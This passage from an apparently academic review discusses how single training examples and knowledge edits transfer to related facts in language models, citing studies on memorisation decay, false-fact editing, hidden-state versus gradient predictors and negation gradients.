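To compare the sizes of shifts, one could divide each row by its diagonal entry, the shift in the trained sentence itself, much as He and Su did with their relative similarity. But Sun and colleagues found that priming did not follow memorisation in Llama and Gemma, so the diagonal may be a poor guide to how far an edit should spread. One could also regress transfer on the surprise of the training item, as Prasad and colleagues did with the initial surprisal of their test sentences.

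Researchers can also match the edits beforehand. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch and inserted a single passage into one batch of 256 items. The passage was about either a real person, Jimmie Nicol, or an invented one, Gizmo Harrington. They worded the two passages so that both changed the gradient of the whole batch by the same amount, to within 0.14%. A similar match between "taller" and "teacher" sentences would make their rows easier to compare.

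Speck and Shepard measured how long the learning lasted, but not whether it spread to related texts. Fifty steps after seeing a passage, models predicted it measurably better than models that had not seen it. By the end of training, more than 9,000 steps later, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. An experimenter who wants to trace a single edit has to look soon after making it, as Rozner and Shain do.

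### Single facts in newer models

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught single false facts to more recent models, the largest of which was Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights. To teach a model one false fact, for example that the capital of France is Lyon, they used 150 questions and answers about it and 500 unrelated ones. They then counted how many correct answers became wrong for facts up to five links away. Two facts are linked if they mention the same person, place or thing.

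In Qwen3.5-9B, 94% of correct answers to directly linked questions became wrong, as did 75% of correct answers to questions five links away. This small drop with distance looks more like general damage than selective transfer, and the training could run to about 1,300 steps. Without tight limits on training, a test based on fine-tuning can end up measuring such damage.

Across all edits in the study, facts about things whose names were very similar to the edited one's became wrong 64% of the time, against about 35% for those with dissimilar names. But when Zhang and colleagues compared only facts at the same distance from the same edit, the average correlation between name similarity and error was almost exactly zero. This shows that a pattern across edits can fail to appear within them. Very similar names were rare, however, so the result does not rule out an effect for them.

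The paper's main claim, that edits to popular facts spread more errors, is itself a comparison between edits. A fact counts as more popular when more other facts have the same answer. In the detailed results for Qwen3.5-9B, which cover ten edits of each kind, edits to rare facts caused more errors on average than edits to popular ones (85% against 81%). The evidence that other edits damage popular facts more easily is stronger, because this pattern held whether the edited fact was popular or rare.

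Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tried to predict how editing one fact would affect others before making the edit. They used 1,000 pairs of an edited and an unedited fact in three models, including Llama 3 8B, and measured how much the log-probability of the unedited fact's answer changed. The similarity of the two facts' hidden states at one layer ranked these changes well, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.85. Gradient similarity did worse, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.60.

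Baser and colleagues used specialised editing methods rather than ordinary fine-tuning, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with the gradient formula for transfer. These methods alter selected layers where the model appears to store facts, so similarity at such a layer should predict the edits' effects especially well. The pairs also came from different edits, and the researchers chose them to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to raise correlations. Their result does not show that hidden states would predict single-example perturbation better than gradients.

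Transfer can also be strong between statements that contradict each other, so it does not show that a model treats two statements as equivalent. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) compared the gradients of facts with those of their negations in Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models. If an update that made a fact more likely also made its negation less likely, the gradients should point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity near −1, but the similarity was about 0.85. Training such a model on a statement will therefore tend to make its negation more likely too, presumably because the two have the same subject and almost all the same words.
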